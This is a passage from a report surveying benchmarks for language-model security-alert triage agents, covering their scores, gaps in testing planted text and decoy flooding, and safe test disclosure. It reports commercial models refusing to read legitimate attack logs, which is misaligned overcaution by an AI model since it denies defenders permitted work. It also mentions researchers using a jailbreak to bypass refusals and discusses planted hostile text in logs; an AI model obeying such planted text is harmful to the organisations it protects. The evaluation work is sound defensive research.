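Jajodia and colleagues' SIABench has 135 alerts and 25 longer incidents with 229 questions. GPT-5 judged 98% of the first 100 alerts correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the incidents, answering an average of 82% of questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. The researchers used a jailbreak to keep GPT-5 from refusing any of the tasks. A SOC using the normal version might get worse results, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to read its attack logs.

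*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how far an attack has progressed. The model receives a prepared set of evidence and chooses one of four labels. The best of eight models was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test also checks whether the model's reasons follow from the logs, and correct answers sometimes came with faulty reasons. The benchmark contains no harmless cases, so it can't measure false alarms.

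In two older benchmarks, the model answers questions about security evidence but doesn't have to close or escalate an alert. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) generated 7,542 questions about attacks in a controlled Microsoft cloud environment, which the model answers by searching 57 tables of logs. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about malware and threat-intelligence reports. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), *CyberSOCEval* gives one score for choosing exactly the right options and another for partial overlap. A model that chooses A and B when the right options are A, B and C gets zero on the first score and two thirds on the second.

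| Benchmark | Test material | Planted text | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1,247 alerts with searchable logs | No | No |
| AuditBench (Anand and colleagues) | 51 attack and harmless scenarios | No | No |
| SIABench (Jajodia and colleagues) | 25 incidents and 135 alerts | No | No |
| SecLog-Bench (Wang and colleagues) | 216 sets of evidence from 29 attack scenarios | No | No |
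| ExCyTIn-Bench (Wu and colleagues) | 7,542 questions about 57 log tables | No | No |
| *CyberSOCEval* | Questions about malware and threat reports | No | No |
| OpenSec (Barnes) | 40 simulated incidents per model | Yes | No |

Anand and colleagues state that AuditBench doesn't test attacks designed to evade language models, and Jajodia and colleagues assume that the evidence is intact. OpenSec is the exception because every incident contains planted text. LogInject and the other experiments on planted text also use hostile records, but they test how a model reads or acts on prepared logs, not whether a SOC ultimately finds the attack.

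Other benchmarks cover threat hunting, in which analysts search for attacks without waiting for an alert. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) has 30 tasks that follow a standard sequence from identifying the attacker to responding. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cites a newer threat-hunting benchmark, the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* by Kumar and colleagues.

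Searches of arXiv found no public test that floods a language-model triage agent with decoys, though vendors may have run such tests privately. Canale's work comes closest, but it overloaded the detectors and enlarged the simulated company without flooding the model itself. Estimates of how a deliberate flood would affect an AI triage agent therefore still rest largely on calculation, whereas several groups have measured the effect of planted text.

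Most of the benchmark scores above also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do much better on the same tasks, but a higher score on clean evidence wouldn't show that they are harder to mislead.

### Realism and safe disclosure

Testing on a SOC's own logs is the most realistic option, but those logs can contain personal data and network details that the SOC can't publish. Synthetic logs are easier to share and come with known answers, but they can be too uniform. Activity levels varied much less among the people in Canale's simulated company than among those in real datasets, so Canale repeated the comparison with more varied people. The detection methods ranked in the same order.

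While developing OpenSec, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to take containment action when records lacked believable details about where they came from. A test with unrealistic records could therefore make an agent look more cautious than it would be in a real SOC.

Publishing a test lets other teams check the result, but its hostile material can also help attackers. The test may also enter the training data of later models, which could then score well by recalling the answers. Jajodia and colleagues faced this second problem because their incidents came from public training exercises with published solutions. They reworded the descriptions, renamed the files and removed identifying details. They also tested GPT-5 on four challenges newer than its training data, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly.

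A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring code, the harmless cases, the classes of attack and the results for each class, but keep the exact hostile text private. Independent testers could get access to this text under an agreement, and the SOC could replace part of it regularly. Canale similarly leaves readers to get malware samples from their original sources. Outsiders can't fully repeat the test without the private text, so a vendor that withholds its material should at least let an independent team run the test.

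The test should run on an isolated copy of the triage system, with software that intercepts every command before it takes effect. The SOC can test the human queue by adding artificial alerts to that copy, without sending hostile traffic. This is safer than a live exercise but bypasses the detection rules, so it can't measure how many decoys an attacker could trigger.
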